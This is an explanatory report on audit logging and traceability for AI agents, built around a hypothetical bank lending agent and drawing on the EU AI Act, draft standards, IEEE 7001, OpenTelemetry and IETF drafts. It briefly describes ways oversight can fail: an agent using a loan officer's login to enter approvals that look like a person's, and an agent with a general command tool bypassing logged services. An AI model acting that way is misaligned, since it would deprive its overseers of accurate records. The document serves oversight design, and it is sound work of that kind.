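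This kind of traceability helps verify that a system operated as intended more than it explains why the system reached a particular decision. A log could show that the approved version of the agent handled a €4,000 consumer loan, as intended, without showing why the agent refused the applicant. The draft's explanation also mentions only authorities and providers as needing to verify the system's operation. Applicants who want to understand a refusal need more than this, and the bank may too.

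Agents also make it harder to know which version was running. The lending agent might use a model that another company hosts and updates. If that company changes the model in March, a log that records only the agent's own version number will show the same number in February and April. The provider would need to record the model's version with each decision, along with the agent's instructions and available tools.

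Table 1 of the draft, "Traceability levels", sets additional logging requirements according to the features of the hazardous situations that the provider has identified. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a potential source of harm. Under the table's first requirement, if the harm associated with any identified situation is irreversible, the provider's logs must be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed.

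An irreversible action does not always cause irreversible harm. The lending agent cannot unsend a refusal letter, but the bank can often repair the harm by approving the loan the next day. That may not be enough if the applicant has already lost a house because of the refusal. Some harms also take years to detect. A pattern of discrimination might become visible only when a researcher compares three years of refusals, and a bank that kept its logs for six months would by then have deleted most of the evidence.

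The rule is sensible, but it depends on the provider's foresight. It applies to hazardous situations that the provider has identified, and the draft notes that providers do not necessarily identify every risk before a system goes on the market. The ISO/IEC draft similarly notes that developers cannot fully know what they need to log until the system is running. CEN's draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which should help with future cases but cannot recover events that the system never recorded.

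The draft also groups the events to log by the Act's purposes for logging. CEN's table of contents has separate headings for hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by the deployer. Remote biometric identification has its own requirements, which follow the minimum fields in Article 12.

### The status of the two drafts

Neither text had become a harmonised standard by early December 2026. CEN sent its draft to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage, and StandICT, an initiative that supports European standards experts, also lists it as a final draft.

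On 2 December, Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported that the Commission had cited its first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286. The standard covers quality management and creates no presumption of conformity with Article 12. If CEN publishes the logging standard on schedule, providers of credit-scoring systems will have about six months before their legal duty begins, and the Commission must complete its review in the same period.

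In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, called for more transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for logging because the committees are settling questions that the legislators left open, including how much traceability is enough.

### Logging rules outside the EU

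Bengio and colleagues compare the AI Act with texts from several other jurisdictions. Of the texts in the table below, only the Act creates a binding duty to log.

| Jurisdiction | Text | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic recording of events by high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| China | AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, from a national cybersecurity standards committee | Operational logs of system and user activity in large-model services | No, guidance |
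| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Risks specific to agents, including failures that spread when several agents work together | No, voluntary |
| United States | Federal work on agent security at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | A public request for information and planned reports on security controls, with threats from multiple agents as a separate topic | No |

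China's national computer emergency response centre has also recommended a complete log-audit mechanism for OpenClaw, the open-source agent. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs, whether or not they use AI. Singapore's framework and the American work address agents directly, but neither imposes a logging duty on the lending agent's provider. The AI Act imposes such a duty, although it does not mention agents.

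Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a system's decisions. The texts they cite show broad agreement that operators should keep records, but provide much weaker evidence of agreement that those records should be tamper-evident. None of the passages they quote from the OECD, China or the AI Act requires or recommends this, so a provider could follow the wording of all of them and still keep a log that its own staff could rewrite.

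## Writing a transparency specification that can be tested

The AI Act leaves the provider of the lending agent to decide what its log should contain, and the draft logging standards narrow that choice only a little. IEEE 7001 lets the developer make this choice before building the system. The developer decides how transparent the system has to be to each group of people, writes this down in terms a tester can check, and designs the system to match. The standard covers manuals, certification files and company records as well as logs. Its statement of purpose, as given in Standard Norge's catalogue entry *IEEE 7001*, mentions a credit-scoring system whose incorrect recommendation causes a loan application to be rejected.

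### Five groups, a scale for each and a yes-or-no test

The standard has a separate scale for each of its five groups, from users to lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most a system can achieve). Levels 1 to 5 each describe a property, and the tester decides only whether that property is demonstrably present. Winfield and colleagues describe the five levels as a compromise between making the scale fine enough and keeping the steps easy to tell apart.

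The drafting group set level 1 to require what a well-designed system of the time would be expected to have, or what could easily be added to it. Higher levels went beyond usual practice, and some relied on techniques that researchers were still working on.

Within most groups the levels are cumulative, so a system at level 3 also meets levels 1 and 2. The exception is users, for whom a designer may offer an interactive guide instead of a manual. Winfield and colleagues published a shortened form of the users' levels for robots, based on a June 2020 draft. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), a study of how designers view the standard, gives the August 2021 wording.

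| Level for users | June 2020 draft, for robots | August 2021 draft, for all systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity |
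| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

Schor and colleagues found no significant changes relevant to their study between the later draft and the published standard. The later draft requires information to be "truthful" instead of "honest", and warns against statements that are technically true but framed to mislead.

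### The levels for accident investigators

The investigators' levels matter most for logging. In the 2021 paper by Winfield and colleagues they are as follows:

1. The robot has a recording device that captures the situation around it before and during an accident, and can play it back.
2. A data logger records sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs, with the date and time.
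3. The logger follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions.
4. The logger also records the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers also give investigators tools to visualise the log.

A software agent has no sensors or motors, so its developers have to work out what the specification's terms mean for it. For the lending agent, the surrounding situation is the application and its documents, as received. The inputs include the credit bureau's replies, the commands are instructions from bank staff, and the outputs are payments and letters. A high-level decision is a decision to approve an application, refuse it or pass it to a loan officer.

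Level 3 depends on an existing logging standard. In 2021 there was none for robots in general, although carmakers had a closed one for crash recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposed a draft open standard for a device that records sensor data, movements and control decisions. For agents, the obvious candidates are the two drafts on AI logging that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists among the relevant European standards. The ISO/IEC draft imposes no fixed schema, so a log could satisfy the wording of level 3 in a format the investigator had never seen.

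The published standard words the levels for users differently from the paper, and it may do the same for these levels. IEEE approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022, both after the paper appeared (IEEE, 2022). The IEEE Standards Association confirms that the final version kept five groups and five levels for each. Developers should take the exact requirements from the standard itself, which IEEE provides free of charge.

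### A specification for a hospital cleaning robot

IEEE 7001 calls the assessment of an existing system a System Transparency Assessment. A System Transparency Specification sets the transparency levels for a system before or during its design. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with an invented company, nextVac, that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals, clinics and care homes.

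The company begins by visiting healthcare facilities and talking to their staff, managers and cleaning contractors. It then writes the transparency specification and, after that, an initial product design. It carries out an ethical risk assessment of the design, checking for harms such as deception or loss of privacy as well as physical injury. The company revises its documents until the product is feasible, suits its customers and deals with the risks.

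| Group | Level | What nextVac provides |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1 and 2 | Lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, visible cues to its sensors, and public information about stored data |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the system and its validation, and a simulation |
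| Accident investigators | 3 | A logger that records high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all three |

The company also has to explain why it does not provide more transparency. It leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions for users because the robot has only a few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds. It does not log reasons or build visualisation tools for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Winfield and colleagues see value in asking for such justifications, though their outline gives them only for users and investigators.

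Writing down the reason for a transparency level also helps readers notice when the level should be reconsidered. If nextVac later installs software that learns cleaning routes from experience, anyone who reads the specification can see that the argument for not logging reasons no longer holds. They couldn't tell this from the level alone.

### A specification for the lending agent

IEEE 7001 has its own credit-scoring example, which Schor and colleagues reproduce. It treats loan applicants as users and recommends levels 1 to 3 for them, so that they can understand an assessment and seek redress if it is wrong. The bank's specification could start from this example.

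| Group | Level | Reason for the level | What the bank leaves out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (applicants and loan officers) | 1, 2 and 3 | Applicants need to know what the agent considers and why it refused them. Officers need training to take over the larger loans. | Level 4, because "what if" answers would help a fraudster find an income that gets approval. Level 5, because most applicants meet the agent once. |
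| Public and bystanders | 1 and 2 | Every letter identifies its writer as an automated system. Payslips contain data about employers, who should be able to learn what the bank stores. | Higher levels, because the agent deals only with people who apply. |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Certifiers can run invented applications through a simulation of the agent. | Higher levels, which may require source code and details of training data, because another company owns the model. |
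| Accident investigators | 5 | The agent's behaviour is too varied to infer its reasons from its actions, and nobody can read 80,000 events a day without tools. | Nothing |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | In a discrimination case, a court may ask who set the loan limit and who assessed the risks. | Level 5, until an outside audit shows a need for it. |

Fraud is a good reason to limit "what if" questions, but honest applicants lose something too. One designer told Schor and colleagues that an explanation without next steps would only frustrate a rejected applicant. The bank could address this by including in each refusal what the applicant might correct or change. The specification should admit that the reason given for certifiers describes an obstacle rather than a lack of need.

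The levels aren't yet detailed enough for a programmer to build from. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that a transparency requirement has to produce notices, documents and logs with specific fields and a controlled vocabulary, so that people can compare them. Each of the bank's requirements therefore needs a trigger, required content, a time limit and a pass criterion.

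| Trigger | Content | Time limit | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a tool call, even one that a permission check blocks | Application number, time, tool, input, and the result or refusal | 1 second after the result | The log matches the tester's own list of 3,000 calls, 100 of them forbidden |
| The credit bureau has not replied after 10 seconds | The query, the waiting time and what the agent did next | 1 second after the agent's next step | The tester blocks 50 replies and finds 50 complete entries |
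| The agent approves, refuses or refers an application | Amount, limit in force, version of the model and instructions, income used and its source, and grounds from a fixed list | Before the letter leaves | In 200 trial decisions, every field is complete and no letter is earlier than its entry |
| A refused applicant asks why | The main grounds, the figures used, and how to correct a mistake | 1 minute | In at least 95 of 100 trial refusals with one planted cause, the explanation names that cause |
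| An investigator enters an application number | A timeline of all its events, including the second agent's, with gaps marked | 30 seconds | For 50 trial applications, the timeline matches the tester's list and marks every entry the tester deleted |

A pass is stronger evidence when the test includes more trials. If a tester makes 500 calls and finds no missing entries, the true rate of missing entries could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the bank would fail to log about 480 of its 80,000 daily events. With 3,000 calls and none missing, the upper limit falls to 0.1%, or 80 events a day. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but logging failures often come in bursts when a server is busy, so part of the trial should run under a full day's load.

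The ten seconds and the 95 explanations out of 100 are judgements, and another bank might reasonably choose other figures. Once they are in the specification, a regulator or a customer can challenge them.

### Transparency as a quality among others

Requirements engineers, who turn what people want from a system into specifications for developers, distinguish functional from non-functional requirements. A functional requirement describes what a system does, such as sending a letter, and a non-functional requirement describes how well it does so, such as how quickly or securely. Transparency begins as a non-functional requirement, but the parts that make it testable are often functions. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) includes transparency needs, such as documentation and audit trails, in both functional and non-functional specifications.

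*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) shows how to turn a quality required of an agent into specific functions. The method starts with a broad goal, such as accountability, and divides it into smaller ones: recording all actions, preserving their origins and supporting compliance reviews. These lead to tasks a programmer can carry out, such as logging each tool call with its parameters or linking an action to the request that triggered it. The engineer then marks whether each task helps or hurts the other goals. In Yu's model, an audit trail strongly helps trust and compliance but hurts performance.

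Agents make this bookkeeping harder. Yu counts the non-functional goals each task affects. Tasks in an earlier case study of a media shop typically affected two at most, but a call to a language model affects at least four: security, cost, reliability and the ability to observe the system. When several controls apply to one call, their order matters. If a permission check stops a forbidden payment before the audit trail starts recording, the log omits the attempt, which may be the event an investigator most needs. This is why the bank's requirement for tool calls includes blocked calls.

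Logging conflicts only mildly with speed for the lending agent. If the agent waited 50 milliseconds after each of its 40 events to confirm that the entry was stored, an application would take two seconds longer. No applicant would notice, though the same delay at every step could be dangerous in a car. Writing entries in the background avoids the delay but risks losing the latest ones if the software crashes. The specification can require the agent to wait only for the entry that records its decision and let it write the rest in the background.

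Storing an applicant's documents once per application, and referring to them in log entries, can reduce both storage costs and privacy risk. If every entry instead contained a full copy of the documents, at about 500 kilobytes, the log would grow by 40 gigabytes a day rather than a little over one. There would also be 40 copies of each payslip to protect instead of one.

Transparency's conflicts with security and privacy are harder to settle. Winfield and colleagues note that secrecy is often the first line of defence in security, and that an explanation from a robot toy might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. A partial solution is to disclose what protections are in place without revealing the information they protect. In one of the standard's scenarios, about medical decisions, the person checking verifies that the system encrypts patient data and exposes it only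 to a limited list of providers, without needing to see any of the data.

### Weaknesses, and what the drafters reply

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a lending agent with a decent user manual and no log would comply. Winfield and colleagues say that calling a system simply "compliant" would be misleading, and that the correct description gives its level for every group. They add that the minimum may be adequate for some harmless uses, and that an ethical risk assessment should guide how much more a system needs. This is a fair answer for a careful buyer who asks for all the levels, but a hurried buyer may see only the word "compliant" in a brochure.

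The yes-or-no test also checks whether a property is present, not whether it helps anyone. The definition of transparency covers usefulness in principle, since it requires information to be in a form meaningful to its recipient, but people may disagree about whether it is. A software engineer interviewed by Schor and colleagues could not say whether a system provided "accessible information", because the level did not specify which users it meant or what they needed to know. Winfield and colleagues concede that the drafters sometimes struggled to foresee why a group would want transparency, and therefore what to require.

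Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers, each of whom considered one of levels 1 to 3 in one of the standard's own scenarios. Four found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven found it inappropriate. Eleven of the 22 discussed credit scoring, and all of them had objections. The sample was small and mostly European, and the interviewees judged short definitions rather than finished products, but the standard explicitly names designers as its audience. Users may have more reason to complain, since *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), which surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers, found that current transparency practice served users worst.

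A developer can add the missing test for "meaningful". The bank could show 20 refusal letters to 20 people with no banking experience and require that at least 16 correctly state the reason for the refusal and what the applicant can do next. Two testers could then agree on whether the letters meet the requirement.

When the drafters set the upper levels, some of those levels required techniques that did not exist in a usable form, including the "why" and "what if" functions for robots. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that assessing a system is worthwhile even when it exposes gaps, because honestly stating what a system lacks is itself a form of transparency. By August 2021 the draft described all levels as technically feasible. Agents built on language models can now easily answer "why did you do that?", but testing whether an agent gives an answer does not show whether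 the answer is true.

For agents, the standard's most serious gap may be its scope. According to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), the standard covers how subsystems interact within a system, but not the transparency of one system to another. If the bank treats the agent that checks payslips as part of the lending system, the standard covers communication between the two agents. If the bank buys the checks as a service from another company, the standard may not cover it. The bank can avoid this uncertainty by defining the system in its specification to include both agents, and by requiring the supplier in its contract to provide the payslip agent's log.

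The standard also gives designers no advice on how to build any of this. Winfield and colleagues accept this as a limitation, but consider its clear processes for specification and assessment a strength. In Schor and colleagues' survey of 40 designers, 24 gave lack of time as an obstacle to reaching the levels, 18 mentioned conflicting priorities, and several wanted worked examples.

### Use since publication

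There is little evidence that developers have adopted IEEE 7001 widely. Of the 22 designers Schor and colleagues interviewed, 18 used no standards for the parts of a system that users see, but the interviews took place in late 2021, before the final version of IEEE 7001 came out. Winfield and colleagues had hoped that their standard would be used in the real world and lead to more specific standards for fields such as vehicles or healthcare. In December 2025, IEEE still listed 7001 as active but showed no other standards or current projects from the group that wrote it.

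The standard has had some influence on auditing and certification. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a resource for AI audits, cites it. The IEEE Standards Association presents it as a complement to its certification programme, CertifAIEd. IEEE (2022) published separate transparency criteria for that programme, based on the factors that promote or inhibit transparency in a system or an organisation.

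iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) describes a newer international standard, which Europe adopted unchanged. The standard classifies the information an AI system's developers might disclose and relates it to what different stakeholders need. The bank could use it to choose what to disclose, and IEEE 7001 to decide how transparent to be with each group.

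## Choosing which events to record and whom to link them to

The bank's specification requires an entry for every tool call and every decision. The engineers still have to choose what else to log, where in the software to record it, and how to link each entry to a loan application and to whoever was responsible. Designers of aircraft, cars and robots faced these choices earlier.

### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

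United States aviation rules require large airliners built since August 2002 to record at least 88 measurements and keep the last 25 hours of them. These include the time, altitude, airspeed and heading, and whether the autopilot was on. The pilot's control inputs are recorded separately from the positions of the control surfaces, such as the elevators on the tail, so investigators can see if a pilot pulled back on the controls and the elevators did not move. From the pilot's inputs alone, they might wrongly conclude that the aircraft had responded.

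UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's involvement. It requires a recorder that logs events instead of continuous measurements. The recorder makes an entry when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision, and when the driver overrides the system. Each entry gives the event, any reason for it, the date and time, and the software version. These entries are enough to work out whether the driver or the system was driving, but they do not show what the car's cameras picked up. A separate crash recorder captures physical data, such as the car's speed in the seconds before an impact.

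Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the relevant parts of the robot's internal status, so that investigators could discover how and why the robot caused an accident.

The lending agent's log can use features of all of these. The agent's state changes in distinct steps, so it can log events as the car does. It needs to record commands separately from their effects, as the flight recorder does. It also needs to record some of its internal status, because two identical refusals can have different causes.

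### From possible harms to recording points

To choose which events to record, engineers can first list an agent's actions that could harm someone. They then find the point in the software that each action has to pass through.

| Action | Possible harm | Where every such action passes |
|---|---|---|
| Paying out a loan | The money goes to the wrong account, or goes out twice | The payment gateway |
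| Sending a letter | An applicant receives a wrongful refusal or a false reason | The outgoing mail service |
| Querying the credit bureau | The bank obtains personal data it has no right to | The connection to the bureau |
| Changing a customer's record | The bank loses the correct data | The function that writes to the database |
| Delegating a document check | The agent relies on a misread or forged payslip | The software that passes requests between agents |
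| Saving a note to its own memory | A mistake affects later applications | The memory store |

Some of these actions look harmless at first. A credit query changes nothing at the bank, and a mistaken note in the agent's memory does no damage until the agent uses it for another applicant, perhaps weeks later. Al-Refai and colleagues include documented memory updates among the requirements for accountability.

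The last column matters because programmers otherwise add logging only where they remember to. Yu observes that agent frameworks apply logging inconsistently, and proposes attaching the recording code to the function that carries out the action. The code runs before the action and again when the action finishes or fails. If a programmer later adds a feature that pays through the same function, its payments are logged automatically.

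That condition fails if the agent has a very general tool. An agent that can run any command on a server could send an email without using the bank's mail service. The bank can take the tool away, or it can record events further from the agent, for example at the gateway for all network traffic leaving the server. A record there would cover the email but might show only an encrypted connection to a mail server. The bank's mail service could record the application number and the text of the refusal, so the bank may want both records.

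The program that writes the entry also matters. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that tools and outside services record each request as they observed it at the boundary, not as the agent reported it. An agent's own records can be useful, they argue, but cannot settle a dispute with a third party. Their text is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards.

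*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another draft, recommends an independent recorder once an authority has verified the agent's identity. The recorder could be a gateway, a companion program or an outside monitor. If the agent writes its own entries, the first entry of the session should record this. Sharif reasons that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is true of the program, but the bank that operates both the recorder and the agent may have such an incentive. Both drafts come from individuals, and the IETF has not endorsed either.

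### Why a request is not a record of what happened

A language model acts by writing text that asks for a tool call. Other software reads the text, checks whether the agent has permission, and makes the call or blocks it. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that develops common formats for data about running software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* put the model's request in the record of the call to the model and treat executing the tool as a separate operation with its own name.

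Suppose the lending agent asks the payment gateway to send an applicant €4,000. The gateway might refuse because the account number is invalid, or accept the payment and have the applicant's bank return it the next day. It might also pay but reply too late, so that the agent tries again. The agent's requests would then show two attempts and one confirmation, while the applicant has received €8,000. An investigator can sort this out only if the log holds four things about each action:

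- the request, with the exact values the agent supplied
- the permission, including who or what granted or refused it and under which rule
- the result that the tool returned
- the resulting change, such as the transaction number and the account's balance before and after

The last item should come from the system that changed, because a tool can report success before the change has happened. For example, a mail service may return "accepted" when it has only queued the message.

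Sharif's draft divides this information between two entries. For high-risk systems, it requires an entry before any action that moves money, changes something outside the agent or delegates work, and expects another afterwards. The AI Act itself doesn't contain this rule. If software crashes halfway through a payment, a log that records only completed actions would have no trace of it. With Sharif's approach, the log would show a first entry without a second, so the bank would know to check the payment system to find out what happened.

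In Sharif's format, an outcome of "success" in an entry written before the action means only that the agent had permission to proceed. An analyst who counted every "success" would count most payments twice and include some that never went through. An entry marked "denied" before the action shows that a check refused it. Sharif treats this entry as proof that the software rejected the action before it ran, but only the payment system's own record can confirm whether the refusal stopped the payment.

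### The circumstances of each action

Each decision needs a record of the model's version and the agent's instructions and tools. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded. The two can differ, for instance when a request for a general model name goes to whichever dated version is current. Sharif recommends that each session begin with an entry holding a fingerprint of the agent's configuration (a short code computed from it) and a list of the agent's tools. The fingerprint shows that the configuration changed but not what changed, so the bank must also keep the configuration itself.

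The rules can change during a run too. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose logging every change in permission, along with the old state, the new state, the trigger and the person or program responsible. Suppose the bank raises the lending agent's limit from €5,000 to €10,000 at 10:00, and the agent approves €7,000 at 10:01 on an application that arrived at 9:58. By replaying the changes in order, an auditor can establish that the agent had the authority to approve that amount when it decided.

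When an agent retrieves data, the log needs to contain that data or point to a saved copy. The credit bureau may update its report the next day, and an auditor who repeated the query would then see a report that the agent never had. OpenTelemetry provides an identifier for a data source, but the identifier does not preserve the contents. Developers have to turn on its fields for the agent's instructions and the messages sent to the model. A team that kept the default settings could record exactly how much text the model processed without keeping a copy of it. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, documents fields for a tool call's inputs and result, and suggests storing large contents elsewhere with a reference in the log.

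Sharif's draft goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log for privacy reasons. It allows only fingerprints, with any originals stored in a separate system. An auditor can use a fingerprint to confirm that a given payslip is the one the agent used, but not to learn the applicant's income. If the bank deletes the original, the log entry can no longer help explain a refusal.

People's actions belong in the same log as the agent's. When an officer overrides the agent, Sharif's format records a pseudonym or role for the officer, the reason, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. That last field is easy to leave out and hard to recover afterwards, and without it the bank could count the overrides but not tell how many turned a refusal into an approval. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want to identify the rarer cases in which an action should have gone to a person and didn't.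 Software can search for these by comparing each loan the agent decided alone with the limit in force at the time.

Sharif asks for each error's code and category, and whether the agent could continue. Blocked actions get a reason from a fixed list, such as a missing permission or an apparent repeat of an earlier request. The fixed list lets the bank notice a rise in refused permissions from two a day to 200, which could mean someone has misconfigured the agent or is manipulating it.

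An expected event that doesn't occur can't trigger an entry, so a program has to keep track of what should happen and by when, and make an entry if the event hasn't happened by then. The lending agent can do this for a late credit report, but it can't report its own crash. Sharif therefore assigns that task to monitoring software, which looks for sessions that began but never closed and writes the closing entry, marked as a failure. If the bank opened 2,000 sessions yesterday and closed 1,997, it has three applications to look for.

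### How identifiers turn entries into a tree

Most agents work on several cases at once, so entries from different cases are mixed together in the log. Large websites have the same problem, because one click can set off work on dozens of servers. Engineers solved it with distributed tracing, which records each operation as a span with a start and end time. All spans from the same original request share a trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. Software can use these three values to rebuild the whole tree of operations.

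OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define names for agent operations, including `invoke_agent` for running an agent, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `retrieval` for a search of stored data. They also define fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation and the model.

The table below shows three entries for application 48213, a request for €4,000. The identifiers are shortened. The full tree would have about 40 entries, including the payment and the letter.

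| Field | Entry 1: the decision | Entry 2: the delegation | Entry 3: the document check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Span | a1 | b2 | c3 |
| Parent | None | a1 | b2 |
| Operation | `invoke_agent` | `invoke_agent` | `execute_tool` |
| Start and end | 10:02:11 to 10:02:19 | 10:02:13 to 10:02:17 | 10:02:14 to 10:02:15 |
| Actor | Lending agent, version 3.2 | Lending agent, version 3.2 | Document agent, version 1.8 |
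| On behalf of | Consumer loans department | Consumer loans department | Lending agent, for the consumer loans department |
| Request | Decide application 48213 | Ask the document agent to confirm the income in payslip D-77 | Read the monthly pay in D-77 with payslip reader 5.0 |
| Permission | Granted: amount is under the €5,000 limit | Granted: D-77 only, until 10:07 | Granted: reading only |
| Result | Approved, using an income of €3,400 | "Income confirmed", €3,400 | €3,400, from page 1, line 12 |
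| Resulting change | Status changed from "open" to "approved" | None | None |

Entry 1 starts first and ends last because the decision includes everything beneath it. Suppose the borrower falls behind on payments, and the payslip actually showed €2,400. Starting from entry 1, an investigator finds the income the lending agent used, follows the identifiers down to entry 3, and opens page 1 of the payslip. The payslip reader misread a digit, and both agents relied on the wrong figure. The investigator can then search all other traces for version 5.0 of the reader to find more applicants with the same problem.

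The agent conventions name many of these fields, but the bank would have to define others itself, including the permission and the resulting change. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise consider the web standard for passing trace identifiers between programs a good basis, but think it needs extra fields for identity, delegation and authority.

Engineers who combine formats should check what "parent" means in each. In OpenTelemetry, a span's parent is the operation that started it, while in Sharif's draft an entry's parent is the previous entry in the session, which may not have caused it. If the lending agent queries the credit bureau and delegates the document check at the same moment, both OpenTelemetry spans have the decision as their parent. Sharif's format doesn't allow branching within a session, so each parallel path needs its own session, and the delegation entry has to refer to the new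 session. A program that treated Sharif's parents as causes would wrongly show that the credit query led to the document check.

The OpenTelemetry conventions were still changing in 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June, where they had the status "Development" and no official release by 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in each of the five versions from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, 1.40 added a span for retrieval, and 1.41 required the tool's name in the title of each tool-call span.

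These changes can leave one log with two names for the same field. OpenTelemetry advises makers of existing recording software not to switch to the newer conventions by default, so that users' searches keep working. If the lending agent follows the old conventions and the document agent the new ones, a search by provider under either name finds only one agent's entries. The bank can prevent this by storing the version of the conventions with each entry and translating all entries to one set of names as they arrive.

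### Separate identities for agents and people

Each entry in the example names an actor and the party it acted for. Both are necessary, because a payment the lending agent made for the loans department raises different questions from one the department's staff made themselves. The applicant appears in neither field because the agent works for the bank, even though the decision affects her.

The auditability principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. The traceable identity principle requires every agent to have a unique identifier that others can verify. The agent's credentials, the digital proof of who it is and what it may do, must cover only listed permissions, expire, and not be transferable to another agent. The credit bureau can then check who is asking,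 the bank can later attribute actions to the right agent, and an operator can find a malfunctioning agent to stop it. The principles make the agent's developer responsible for building the logging and the means of granting authority, the deployer for configuring them, and the cloud company for tying credentials to the place where the agent runs, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere.

Delegation needs its own entry. In the format that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, the entry records the delegating agent, the receiving agent, the permissions passed on and when they expire. Each request includes a list of everyone in the chain, starting with the original user, and nobody may remove or reorder the earlier names. The receiving agent should also get narrower permissions than the delegating agent.

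Auditors can check that last condition from the log. In the draft's illustrative entries, an agent with permission to change a user's calendar gives a second agent permission to send email, but no entry shows the first agent receiving that permission. In a real log, an auditor would have to find the missing grant or conclude that the first agent had handed over authority it did not have.

The bank cannot manage a permanent account for every short-lived agent, so software issues each one a credential that lasts a few minutes. The agent's identifier has to remain in the log long after the credential expires, along with the entry showing which other agent created this one and from which software version. Sharif recommends an identifier that stays the same across restarts. For short-lived agents, the bank would want two identifiers, one for the type of agent and one for the individual run. With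 only the type identifier, it could not tell apart the 2,000 document agents that ran on the same day.

An agent may keep running after the person who authorised it has left. If a loan officer starts an agent on a two-week review and leaves the bank after three days, her authorisation could expire, pass to a colleague or require fresh approval. The Singapore Consensus leaves this choice to organisations but expects them to have a policy. Whichever they choose, the log should record the change in authorisation.

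An agent can also sign the requests it sends to other companies. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to every web request, and a website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from that agent. The signature identifies the agent's operator and protects the signed parts of the request from changes in transit. It doesn't identify the user or show that the user wanted the action, so the record of delegation is still necessary.

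### Borrowed credentials and other organisations

The easiest way to connect an agent to a bank's systems is to give it an employee's login. Suppose the lending agent logs in as a loan officer named Keller. The loan system then records that Keller approved 900 loans on Tuesday, and nobody can tell which 12 she decided herself. If one of the 900 was unlawful, Keller cannot prove that she had no part in it. The agent also has all of her permissions, including access to files it does not need, and the bank cannot shut it out without locking her out too.

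Letting an agent use an officer's login does the most damage to the log's evidence of human oversight. If the bank requires an officer to approve loans above the limit, the agent can enter the approval itself, and the entry will look exactly like a person's. The bank can't repair the log later, because no field recorded whether the agent or the officer acted. The bank can avoid this by giving the agent its own credentials and naming the officer in the "on behalf of" field, though this takes some work to set up.

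Identifiers also tend to get lost when a request passes from one organisation to another. When the lending agent queries the credit bureau, the bureau may discard the bank's trace identifier and assign its own. Each company then has a complete record of its own part, but the two records can be matched only by the time and the applicant's name. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. Without linked records from all three, she cannot tell whose agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

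In their solution, each party records its own part and passes the trace identifier and the chain of delegation along with the request. This reduces privacy, because an identifier shared across several companies lets them link a person's activities, and it reveals that a larger process exists and roughly how large it is. The draft suggests using a different identifier for each company, or encrypting the shared one so that only an auditor can read it.

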